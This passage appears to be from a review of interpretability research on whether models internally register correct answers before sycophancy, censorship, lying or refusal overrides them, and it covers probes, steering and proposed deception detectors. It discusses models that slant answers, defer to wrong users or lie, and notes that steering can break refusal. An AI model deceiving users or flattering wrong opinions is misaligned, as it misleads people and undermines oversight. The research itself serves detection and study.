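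### Political censorship

Censorship is a better place to look for an override, because a question about a historical event has a correct answer. But not all censorship replaces that answer with a false one. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish "hard" censorship, such as refusals and error messages, from "soft" censorship, in which a model answers but omits or plays down important facts. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in the six official UN languages. Censorship mostly concerned topics sensitive in the provider's home market and rarely took both forms at once.

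Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined what happens inside nine open models from five companies, most of them Chinese, when they are asked about topics such as Tiananmen Square, Tibet and Xinjiang. In Frank's account, the model first detects a sensitive topic, then "routes" it to a learned policy such as answering, refusing or reframing, and finally generates the text.

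Linear probes separated sensitive questions from matched controls perfectly at every layer tested in all nine models, but Frank shows that this result means very little. Probes also separated food questions from technology questions perfectly, and from the third layer onwards in Qwen3-8B they even fitted randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a probe has far more adjustable weights than examples, so it can fit almost any labelling.

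A harder test is to train the probe on five sensitive topics and try it on the sixth. At the best layer in each model, accuracy was 94–100%, while with shuffled labels it was about 50%. The models therefore represent something general about political sensitivity. But sensitivity is a property of the question rather than the answer, and a model could recognise that Tiananmen is a sensitive topic without the facts of 1989 ever becoming the leading candidate for its reply.

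Frank then removed the direction for political sensitivity in four models, which by Frank's account ended censorship in all of them and led to accurate answers in three. In the human ratings, however, accurate answers across those three models rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but mostly produced errors, such as describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate, though some of the interventions were strong enough to garble the text. Frank infers that Qwen's direction also carries facts about the topic. Qwen had refused more often than the other three models, so it had the most room for recovery, but removing the direction did not recover the correct answers.

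The interventions worked best about 40–65% of the way through the network and less well in later layers, which doesn't favour a late override either. Frank takes this to mean that the model's policy is already set by the late layers, but cautions that the three steps are a description, not an observed circuit.

Detecting a sensitive topic didn't determine how a model responded to it. Yi-1.5-9B recognised sensitive questions but never refused them in English. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. Its English answers show that it has learned the facts, but not that it retrieved them before refusing in Chinese, because they come from different runs. Reasoning models might allow a closer look at this step. Frank cites Cyberey and Evans (2025), who found directions in DeepSeek-R1 associated with suppressing its written thoughts.

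Newer models may also censor without refusing. On the 16 Chinese questions, Qwen2.5-7B refused once, Qwen3-8B four times and two Qwen3.5 models not at all. The average slant of their answers rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00, on a scale where 1 is neutral and 5 is propaganda. Another language model assigned these scores, which are probably too high, since in a separate check a human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 answers it labelled evasive. Still, counting only refusals would suggest that the newest models had stopped censoring. The slanted answers are more relevant to the overwriting hypothesis than the refusals, because they can contradict facts that the model has learned.

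Frank's results also suggest that political censorship and safety refusal are largely separate. In four of five models, the directions for the two were almost perpendicular at every layer. In GLM-4-9B, their cosine similarity was 0.93 in an early layer but fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political questions. An earlier estimate from only eight pairs of safety prompts was misleading for several models, and Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90.

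### Thirty-one sensitive facts

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, compared true and false statements directly. For each of 31 facts about topics that are sensitive in China, Sanchez measured

$$\text{margin} = \log P(\text{true statement}) - \max_i \log P(\text{false statement}_i)$$

A positive margin means that the model considers the true statement more probable than any of the false ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

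| Framing | True statement preferred | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 9 (89%) | +3.95 |
| Pointed | 2 of 9 (22%) | −4.42 |
| Accusatory | 3 of 8 (38%) | −2.30 |
| Provocative | 1 of 5 (20%) | −6.18 |

Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge but suppresses it as the framing becomes more intense. But the facts change along with the framing. For Tiananmen, the neutral statement is that the government used troops against protesters in 1989, while the provocative one is that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China. The model might have learned the first fact better than the second, or the false alternatives to the second might sound more plausible. Isolating the effect of framing would require testing the same facts at all four levels of framing. The trend also reverses within some topics. For COVID, the margin was −9.77 for the neutral fact and +1.28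 for the accusatory one.

These results come from the base version of Qwen3-8B, so later training as an assistant can't have caused them, although Sanchez presents suppression as an effect of such training. They also cover only the model's output, so even a perfectly controlled version of the experiment wouldn't show whether the true statement had been ahead in an earlier layer.

Sanchez then trained a small correction to the model's final hidden state on 15 of the facts. Across three model sizes, the corrected models preferred the true statement for 11–39% of the held-out facts, compared with about 6.5% for uncorrected models in the same test. But when Qwen3-8B ran normally, it preferred the true statement for 14 of the 31 facts, or 45%. These baselines differ, so it is hard to tell how much hidden knowledge the correction recovered.

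### Recognising that a question has no answer

The cotangent of −540° is undefined, but some models answer 0. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) examined whether such models fail to detect that a question is impossible, or detect it and answer anyway. The study tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on matched pairs of answerable and impossible questions about mathematics and code.

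A single direction in the hidden state separated the two kinds of question before the model began its reply, with an average AUROC of 0.939. To find it, Du and Hu first removed the 100 main ways in which answerable questions differ from one another, so that topic and format would matter less. Its cosine similarity with the safety-refusal direction averaged only 0.087. They call the failure a routing problem, in which the model recognises the impossibility but the refusal mechanism doesn't use that information. (Without the removal step, the average similarity was 0.240 and the highest was 0.781. Du and Hu attribute most of the difference to features that answerable questions share.)

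Safety refusal may be the wrong comparison here. The models almost never answered an impossible question with words like "I can't". When they handled one well, they recognised that it was invalid, for instance by noting that a value is undefined. Because this is a correct answer rather than a refusal, there was little reason to expect the safety-refusal direction to be involved. Du and Hu made a more suitable comparison by contrasting replies that recognised the problem with replies that missed it. The direction from this contrast had an average similarity of 0.40 with the recognition direction, which suggests a partial connection.

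The recognition direction can also influence the output. When Du and Hu added it to Mistral-7B's activations on answerable questions, the model treated the questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than with a random direction. The effect was weaker or less consistent in the other three models they tested closely. None of this shows that "undefined" was ever the leading answer to the cotangent question before "0" replaced it. Tracking both answers with a lens would be a fairly simple way to find out.

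*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examined next-token predictions for questions about things that don't exist. Asked for the capital of Norlandia, Gemma-2-2B often invents one. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones. Near the end of the network, the logit lens gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the first fragment of the invented name. Removing the component that distinguished real from invented entities hardly changed this prediction, so the output barely used that information at that depth. A refusal was not the leading prediction there.

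Galeone and colleagues also compared a direction for detecting invented entities with one for refusing. They built each from the output matrix by subtracting the average vector of one set of words from that of another. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 in this model and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, and training as an assistant barely changed it. They interpret this consistency as a stable property of language models.

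The choice of words could explain much of it. The detection direction uses five words on each side and the refusal direction uses four. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the word vectors had the same length and were perpendicular, these three words alone would give

$$\cos = \frac{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}-\frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\frac{10}{25}}\,\sqrt{\frac{8}{16}}} \approx 0.11$$

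Real word vectors don't meet these conditions exactly, but the result is close to the reported 0.12. A detection direction built from activations avoids the problem. Its similarity with the refusal direction was −0.06, which is better evidence that detecting an invented entity and refusing to answer are separate.

The angle doesn't predict behaviour anyway. Llama-3.2-1B had a similarity of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented entity in the test, while Gemma usually made something up. When Galeone and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations along a mixture of the two directions, refusals of subtly invented facts rose from 13% to 60%, but the push caused only one mistaken refusal on 55 questions about real things. Gemma's own signal must therefore have helped determine which questions it refused, though that signal was usually too weak to cause a refusal by itself.

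### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

When models do refuse, the mechanism seems to depend less on the reason. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. A set might include questions about a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't supply, and a real person's, which it shouldn't. The other two questions change the target so that the model can answer. They kept only sets for which all six models refused the first two questions and answered the other two.

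Son and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each reason from the refused questions and their answerable counterparts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, between a quarter and halfway through the network. This is far higher than the values found by Du and Hu and by Galeone and colleagues, but Son and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal, whereas the other two studies compared recognising a problem with refusing. A model can recognise a reason to refuse without acting on it, and once it refuses, much of the process is the same for both reasons. Some of the similarity may also come from the topics, since categories such as personal data and cybersecurity abuse could make even a question about a fictional person look like a safety matter.

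A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge-based refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge-based refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the component the two types share, while knowledge-based refusals depend more on a separate judgement about whether the model can answer.

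Son and colleagues find that the two reasons for refusing diverge sharply only in the last layers, and they call the process "commit-then-specify". In their account, the model first commits to refusing, and late layers then supply the reason. In the final layer, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". This late change adds a reason to a refusal rather than replacing an answer. It may also be less sudden than it appears. They measured the divergence against a direction taken from the final layer, which would tend to make late layers stand out, although directions from a range of other layers gave similar results. The lopsided probe results were already present in early layers, so the last layers probably strengthen a distinction the model made much earlier.

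## Whether the behaviours share components or directions

In twelve open models, many of the attention heads that respond to a user's wrong opinion also respond to false statements in general, but they write somewhat different information in the two tasks. Removing these heads makes most of the tested models more sycophantic and at least one less sycophantic. Sycophancy shares fewer heads with instructed lying, and researchers have barely compared refusal or unlearning with the other behaviours.

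### Layers, heads and directions

Two behaviours can share a mechanism in at least three senses. The same layers may matter for both, the same heads may matter for both, or the same direction in the residual stream may carry the signal for both. A toy example with a residual stream of only two numbers shows how behaviours can share a mechanism in one sense but not another. When the user's opinion is wrong instead of correct, head 6 in layer 15 changes its output by (3, 0). The table shows four ways the same model might register that an isolated statement is false.

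| Head that responds to a false statement | Change in what it writes | Same layer | Same head | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 6 | (0, 3) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Layer 15, head 2 | (3, 0) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Layer 15, head 2 | (0, 3) | Yes | No | No |
| Layer 20, head 1 | (3, 0) | No | No | Yes |

Behaviours that share a head also share a layer, but no other kind of sharing implies another. A probe trained on sycophancy would respond to changes in the first number, so it would detect false statements in the bottom row, where the behaviours share only a direction, but not in the top row, where they share a head.

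Shared layers are the weakest evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a user's opinion starts to affect the last position at around layer 12, instructed lies arrive there at around layer 13, and the refusal direction is clearest at layer 11. These depths are close, but a 32-layer model does much of its work on any question in that range. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, took a refusal direction and a sycophancy direction from the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B and found that the two signals arise quite differently. A set of 699 connections between components, 0.3% of the candidates, was enough to rebuild the refusal signal almost completely. The sycophancy signal needed 16,451 connections to pass the researchers' threshold, although 3,403 came close. (They produced sycophancy by instructing the model to be sycophantic, so their result may not carry over to a model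 that gives up a correct answer.)

### Ranking heads in twelve models

Pandey makes the most detailed case for shared heads, using twelve models from five companies with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study compares four pairs of conditions:

- **Sycophancy:** the user states a wrong or a correct answer and asks, "Am I correct?"
- **"Factual lying":** the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, and the statement is either false or true.
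- **Instructed lying:** the prompt tells the model to lie by asserting a particular wrong answer, or tells it to answer truthfully.
- **Opinion agreement:** the model agrees or disagrees with a claim that has no factual answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza."

The name "factual lying" is misleading, because the model isn't lying. It is judging true and false statements.

For each head $h$, Pandey measures how much its average output at the last prompt token differs between the two conditions:

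$$w_h = \big\|W_O^h\,(\bar v_h^{+} - \bar v_h^{-})\big\|$$

Here $\bar v_h^{+}$ and $\bar v_h^{-}$ are the head's average values in the two conditions, and $W_O^h$ turns them into what the head adds to the residual stream. In a model with $N$ heads, the top $\sqrt{N}$ count as important for the task. Two random sets of that size would share about one head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and 21 of its top 32 for sycophancy are also in its top 32 for judging statements.

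Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Pandey also ranked heads for instructed lying in seven models. One of these, Llama-3.3-70B, is a retrained version of a model in the original twelve.

| Model | Top heads compared | Sycophancy and judging statements | Sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 (87%) | 6 (40%) |
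| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 (62%) | 7 (27%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 (75%) | 11 (34%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 (74%) | 25 (74%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 (72%) | 20 (62%) |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 (25%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 (71%) | 26 (36%) |

The median for instructed lying is only 36%. Some of those shared heads may be responding to wording rather than falsehood, because one prompt calls the model dishonest and the other calls it honest. The lying prompt also names the wrong answer, so the model can copy it without working out the right one.

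Sycophancy and judging statements share more heads than their shared layers would explain. Pandey tested this in eight models by shuffling the head labels within each layer 10,000 times, which keeps the number of important heads per layer the same. The real overlap was larger than chance in all eight (p < 0.0001). The overlap depends partly on whether a task involves judging correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy shared 13 of 15 heads with a question-answering task that did, but only 5 of 15 when that part of the task was removed. Only one shared head would be expected by chance, so some of these heads seem to respond to almost any contrast.

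The ranking measures the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't distinguish the top row of the invented example from a case in which the head writes the same thing in both tasks. It also doesn't measure whether a head affects the answer. To check this, Pandey patched heads one at a time in three models and ranked them by their effect on the output. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for judging statements had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is more than the 0.2 expected by chance, but a much weaker result than 21 out of 32.

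### Connections between heads

Two tasks could use the same heads but connect them differently. Pandey therefore used path patching to measure connections, each running from one head to a later head or to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy correlated at 0.993 with their effects on judging statements. Over the 216 connections measured in all three tasks, including instructed lying, the correlations were 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.988 to 0.995.

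These correlations are high but easy to overinterpret, because a few large values can dominate a correlation. If 270 connections had almost no effect and the other 5 had large effects in both tasks, the correlation would be close to 1 even if the 270 small effects were unrelated. Something like this may be happening in Phi-4, where connections from the shared heads restored 90–102% of the difference between conditions and connections from other heads restored almost none. The tasks also have similar outputs, since in both the model endorses or rejects a claim. Tracing an unrelated yes-or-no task in the same way would show how much of the correlation comes from connections that serve any such decision.

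Path patching between heads took too much compute in Llama-3.3-70B, so Pandey measured only each head's direct effect on the output. Connections from the shared heads had 2,248 times the effect of those from other heads for sycophancy and 1,732 times for judging statements, but only 6 times for instructed lying. This again suggests that instructed lying differs from the other two.

### Removing the shared heads

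When Pandey zeroed the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey interprets this as evidence that the heads control deference and not knowledge. That seems fair for this model, but it weakens the idea that one circuit plays the same role in both tasks. If the model relied on these heads to recognise false statements, zeroing them should have lowered its accuracy. Either other heads can compensate, or these heads respond to false statements but aren't needed to judge them.

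Two other models also kept their accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B went from 68.5% to 67.5%. Qwen3-8B stayed at 50%, but that result is uninformative because guessing would also give 50%.

The effect on sycophancy also changes sign between models. Zeroing the shared heads moved five of six models towards agreeing with the user, although in Mistral-7B the shift was only 1.5 times as large as when zeroing other heads with equally large output weights. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads instead cut sycophancy by 61 percentage points. The heads therefore seem to reduce agreement with wrong opinions in Gemma but increase it in Qwen3. The ranking finds heads that respond to errors in both models, but it can't predict how the rest of the network uses that response.

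In the largest models, the shared heads may not be necessary. Replacing the outputs of 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Pandey attributes this to backup components and relies instead on removing the whole sycophancy direction from the residual stream. Removing the direction raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B, by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. However, a model that accepts every wrong opinion may have started agreeing with everything, and Pandey acknowledges not checking how the removal affects neutral text.

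### What the heads write

The directions are related, but less closely than the list of heads suggests. For the 20 most important heads in each of six models, Pandey compared what a head writes when the user is wrong with what it writes when a statement is false. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.43 and 0.56 in the other five. Each of those five had at least one head that wrote in somewhat opposite directions in the two cases. For the residual stream as a whole, the similarity ranged from 0.44 to 0.73. Shuffled labels often gave high values too. In Llama-3.1-8B the real similarity was 0.44, and 5% of shuffles reached 0.38 or more.

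Opinion agreement is the clearest case of behaviours sharing heads but not a direction. In five models, its top heads overlapped with those for sycophancy and judging statements far more than expected by chance, but the opinion direction was almost perpendicular to the factual one (absolute cosine below 0.14). These models match the top row of the invented example. Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks had small effects on opinion agreement, with opposite signs in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, so Pandey doesn't claim that these heads have one consistent role in it.

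The shared direction may partly represent the reply the model is about to give. When Pandey multiplied the direction by Gemma's output matrix, one end favoured words such as "none" and "nothing" and the other favoured "yup" and "agreed". A model that usually resists wrong opinions rejects them and accepts correct ones, as it does with false and true statements, so a direction for rejecting a claim would appear in both tasks. Qwen3-8B is some evidence against this explanation, because it agreed with every wrong opinion and a probe for wrong opinions still worked on false statements. But the model may have favoured "yes" less strongly when the user was wrong, which a probe could detect.

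Simple algebra explains Chen and colleagues' objection that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. Suppose a head writes $o$ whenever the user states an opinion, and also writes $+t$ if the opinion is correct or $-t$ if it is wrong. The difference between the two prompts is

$$(o + t) - (o - t) = 2t$$

The opinion signal $o$ cancels, so the method can't find a head that carries only the opinion. Chen and colleagues instead compare a prompt that contains an opinion with one that doesn't, so $o$ doesn't cancel. The two methods could find different heads in the same model, and both could describe those heads correctly.

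The objection doesn't refute the claim that models register the user's error, since that claim requires heads that reflect truthfulness. But it does mean that the user's influence may enter somewhere other than the shared heads. Pandey answers a related concern, that the shared heads merely write a general truth direction, by noting that their cosines would then be 1, not 0.43 to 0.81. This shows that the heads write more than a single truth signal, but not that they carry the opinion.

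Genadi and colleagues compared sycophancy and truthfulness directions under a different kind of pressure, where the user only expresses doubt. In Gemma-3, 32% of the top 32 heads for sycophancy were also top heads for truthfulness, and the two directions had an average per-head cosine of −0.22. Steering towards truthfulness improved the model's first and second answers but hardly reduced its tendency to switch between them. Steering against sycophancy reduced harmful switches with little effect on accuracy.

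The type of pressure is a more likely explanation for the limited overlap than differences in prompt format, since Chen and colleagues found that doubt and stated opinions rely on largely different heads. Pandey attributes the limited overlap to prompt format and says that the shared-heads study used identical templates for both tasks. But the templates in that study's appendix are identical only within each task. One task uses the question "Am I correct?" and the other uses a question about whether a statement is true or false.

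### Shared heads after further training

The overlap persists after training that changes how often a model is sycophantic. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B start from the same base weights, but the later version has newer assistant training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the earlier version to 3.5% in the later one, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Zephyr-7B, a retrained Mistral model, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, but the correlation between the two head rankings was almost unchanged (0.846 to 0.848).

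Pandey also ran a controlled version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training on a thousand pairs reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on sycophancy detected false statements about as well after DPO as before, with its AUROC falling by at most 0.026. Training on shuffled preferences changed the AUROC by at most 0.002.

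The paper takes this to mean that training changes the path to agreement and leaves the error signal in place. That would fit the "registered-but-overridden" account. The result would also follow if the heads evaluate claims in general, since training a model to disagree with users should not remove that ability. In either case, the shared heads are a poor indicator of how sycophantic a model is.

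### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether one truth direction works in every setting. They wrote or adapted statements for five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. For sycophancy, they used multiple-choice science questions with a user who claims expertise and names an answer. In the dishonest examples, the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user, while in the honest ones, the user names the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

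The probes were trained mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using activations from layer 33 of 80, averaged over the tokens of the reply. When tested on the same kind of truth they were trained on, they had AUROCs above 0.95. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds also worked well on the other four, and one trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, which is close to chance.

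Probes also did poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this setting, Ying and colleagues label true statements as dishonest because such statements go against the instruction. A probe trained with those labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it ranked them mostly backwards.

A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, but that training on one domain often fails to find it. They describe a spectrum from general directions to directions that work for only a few domains or just one. To support this, they repeatedly found a general direction, removed it and trained again. Once the general directions were gone, they could still find directions that separated true from false in a single domain and were near chance elsewhere.

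A general direction in this sense may combine separate signals that the model uses in different settings. Suppose honesty shifts the activations along $u$ for ordinary statements and along a perpendicular direction $v$ for sycophantic replies. A probe along either direction scores 0.5 on the other kind of text, but a probe along $u + v$ works on both. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their general direction steers answers badly.

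A steering test on Llama-3.1-8B used 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a plausible wrong one. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the sycophancy-specific direction lowered it further. All these effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by only 1.05, and the interventions did not reliably change answers. The test also involved factual recall without any pressure from a user, so it doesn't show whether the general direction could reduce sycophancy.

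Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. Transfer was modest even in the base models. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only under stronger constraints on the probe's weights, so it may be less robust there.

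### Why a low cosine can mislead

Ying and colleagues also show that the ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work in place of the other. It predicted transfer between datasets with an $R^2$ of 0.56, while a version that takes account of how the activations vary reached 0.98:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

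Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. For example, two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −99/101, or −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the adjusted cosine is +0.98. The probes' weights differ only on the second number, which hardly changes, so the probes rank almost every example in the same order.

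The adjusted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is unsurprising that it predicts transfer so well. The warning about ordinary cosines is still useful. For instance, Du and Hu's average cosine of 0.087 between recognising an impossible question and refusing for safety doesn't show on its own that the two signals are unrelated in practice.

### How both studies can be right

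Part of the apparent conflict comes from treating heads and directions as the same question. Pandey's main evidence is that the same heads respond in both tasks, whereas Ying and colleagues test whether the same direction works in both. If a head writes in a different direction for each task, Pandey's claim would hold and Ying and colleagues' probes would still fail.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Pandey also trained probes on sycophancy and tested them on false statements. Those probes scored 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B. Pandey argues that probes on the full residual stream pick up details specific to one task, while differences in means isolate what the tasks share. But the paper's appendix describes the successful probes as logistic regressions on the residual stream, the same basic type that Ying and colleagues used, so Pandey's argument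 doesn't explain the gap.

The choice of models may explain more. Ying and colleagues studied Llama and Qwen2.5 models, and none of the three models with high transfer is a Llama or Qwen2.5 model. Pandey reports probe transfer for only one Qwen2.5 model, which scored 0.61, about the same as the Llama assistants.

The tasks also differ. Pandey's user asks, "Am I correct?", which is close to asking whether a statement is true. The probe reads the activations before the model replies and has to detect that the user is wrong, whatever the model then says. In the multiple-choice version, the probe has to detect from the reply whether the model has changed its earlier answer. A model could represent the user's mistake clearly and represent its own capitulation differently.

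The results also depend on the layer. Pandey read most models about 85% of the way through the network, and Ying and colleagues read Llama-3.3-70B about 40% of the way through. In Gemma-2-2B, transfer was 0.83 at layer 22 but 0.67 at layer 14. The difference between layers is larger in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Its directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers and below 0.2 in the middle ones, so a researcher could find one shared direction in an early layer and two separate ones in a middle layer.

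Two behaviours may be hard to control separately even when their directions are separate. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) finds that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy distinct regions of activation space, but that a direction for steering sycophancy overlaps almost equally with the main directions of variation in each (a ratio of 0.94).

The two studies' results on training are compatible too. Pandey gave brief DPO training to models that were already assistants, while Ying and colleagues compared base models with fully trained assistants. Full assistant training could separate the directions even if a little extra training afterwards doesn't change them. Running both sets of prompts on the same models, at the same layers and token positions, would show which of these differences matters most.

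### Refusal, unlearning and truth

No published work appears to measure the angle between a safety-refusal direction and a truth direction. The nearest comparison is between attention heads. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied hallucination (false answers from a model that has access to the correct facts) in Llama-3-8B. They silenced each head in turn and measured how much this lowered the log-probability of a wrong answer relative to a right one. They then did the same for refusals relative to harmful replies, and found a notable overlap between the heads that support wrong answers and those that support refusal.

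They also trained a single hallucination direction and steered the model away from it. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA and the success rate of harmful requests from AdvBench, a safety benchmark.

| Steering away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

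Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that refusal and hallucination share components, so making a model more truthful can make it less safe. The table shows a real trade-off for this intervention, but the accuracy gain was small until the steering was strong enough to damage refusal. Strong steering can weaken refusal for other reasons, which steering along a random direction at the same strength would help to rule out. The researchers also intervened on the 20 heads with the most overlap, and refusal broke down. This confirms that the heads matter for refusal, which is partly why the researchers had selected them, but it is weaker evidence that the heads do the same thing in both behaviours.

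If researchers measured the angle between a refusal direction and a truth direction, the result could depend heavily on how they built the two directions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. At one layer, a trained probe and a difference in means gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.46, although both methods contrasted the same two groups of replies.

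Any comparison of refusal with truth would also have to specify the type of refusal. In Qwen3-4B, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.163 between the directions for declining an ambiguous question and declining for lack of knowledge. Removing the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less often when it lacked knowledge, but barely changed how often it declined harmful requests.

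Researchers deliberately built the known links between unlearning and the other behaviours. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) proposes a method that pushes activations on forgotten material towards a refusal direction instead of a random one, so that the model says it doesn't know. Refusal and unlearning therefore share a direction after this training.

Huu-Tien and colleagues similarly replaced the random vector in their unlearning target with a truth direction, and scores on TruthfulQA rose slightly. When they instead trained the model to remove that direction on the forget set, some scores fell, by as much as 18.4 points in one model. Unlearning can therefore change how truthful a model is on unrelated questions if it targets a truth direction. It is still unknown whether ordinary methods such as gradient ascent or NPO also move that direction, but comparing truth probes on a model before and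 after unlearning would be a fairly easy way to find out.

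## Whether one detector could catch all of them

No study appears to have tested a single detector on all four behaviours. The best results so far come from probes for statements the model represents as false, but such a statement need not have replaced a correct one. These probes can work very well on one kind of deception and do little better than chance on another.

### Four designs

The most direct design looks for the overwriting itself. On the helium question, a "leader-mismatch" detector would work as follows:

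1. Read the logits of the four letters at every layer with a lens.
2. Note any letter that leads by a set margin for several layers in a row.
3. Raise an alarm if that letter isn't the model's final answer.

This design needs no answer key and no examples of deception, but someone has to list the possible answers beforehand. It can't catch pre-emption, because the correct answer never leads in those cases.

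A detector can instead compare a truth probe's output with what the model says. A researcher trains the probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applies it to the claim in the model's reply ("The answer is hydrogen"). The detector flags the reply if the model asserts the claim but the probe scores it as false. The correct answer, helium, doesn't have to rank first at any layer. However, the detector has to find the claim in the reply, and the probe has to keep working when the model is under pressure from a user or has been instructed to lie.

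A "deception probe" ignores the claim and looks for activations typical of a model that is deceiving. Many recent versions follow *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe the recipe:

1. Give the model simple facts, once with a system prompt that asks for honesty and once with one that asks for deception.
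2. Cut each fact off five words before its end, so that the probe can't learn whether the fact itself is true.
3. Train the probe to tell the two prompts apart from the activations at the last five tokens.
4. Average its scores over a new reply, and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

A follow-up probe reads a model's activations at its answer to a question asked after its original reply. To train theirs, Cooney and colleagues tell a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They ask which country a famous city is in, then ask, "did you lie in the last message?" The probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no token, so it has to separate honest denials from false ones.

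In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ask the follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and supply the answer themselves. They score the reply "Yes." and then the reply "No.", and subtract the second score from the first. Suppose a higher score means a falsehood is more likely. After a lie, the scores might be 0.8 for "Yes." and 0.3 for "No.", a difference of +0.5. After an honest reply in a suspicious-looking conversation, they might be 0.6 and 0.9, a difference of −0.3. The subtraction removes whatever raises both scores equally, such as the topic.

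The table shows what each design could catch at best, given how it works and how the four behaviours seem to arise.

| Design | Needed beforehand | Sycophancy | Deliberate falsehood | Refusal | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
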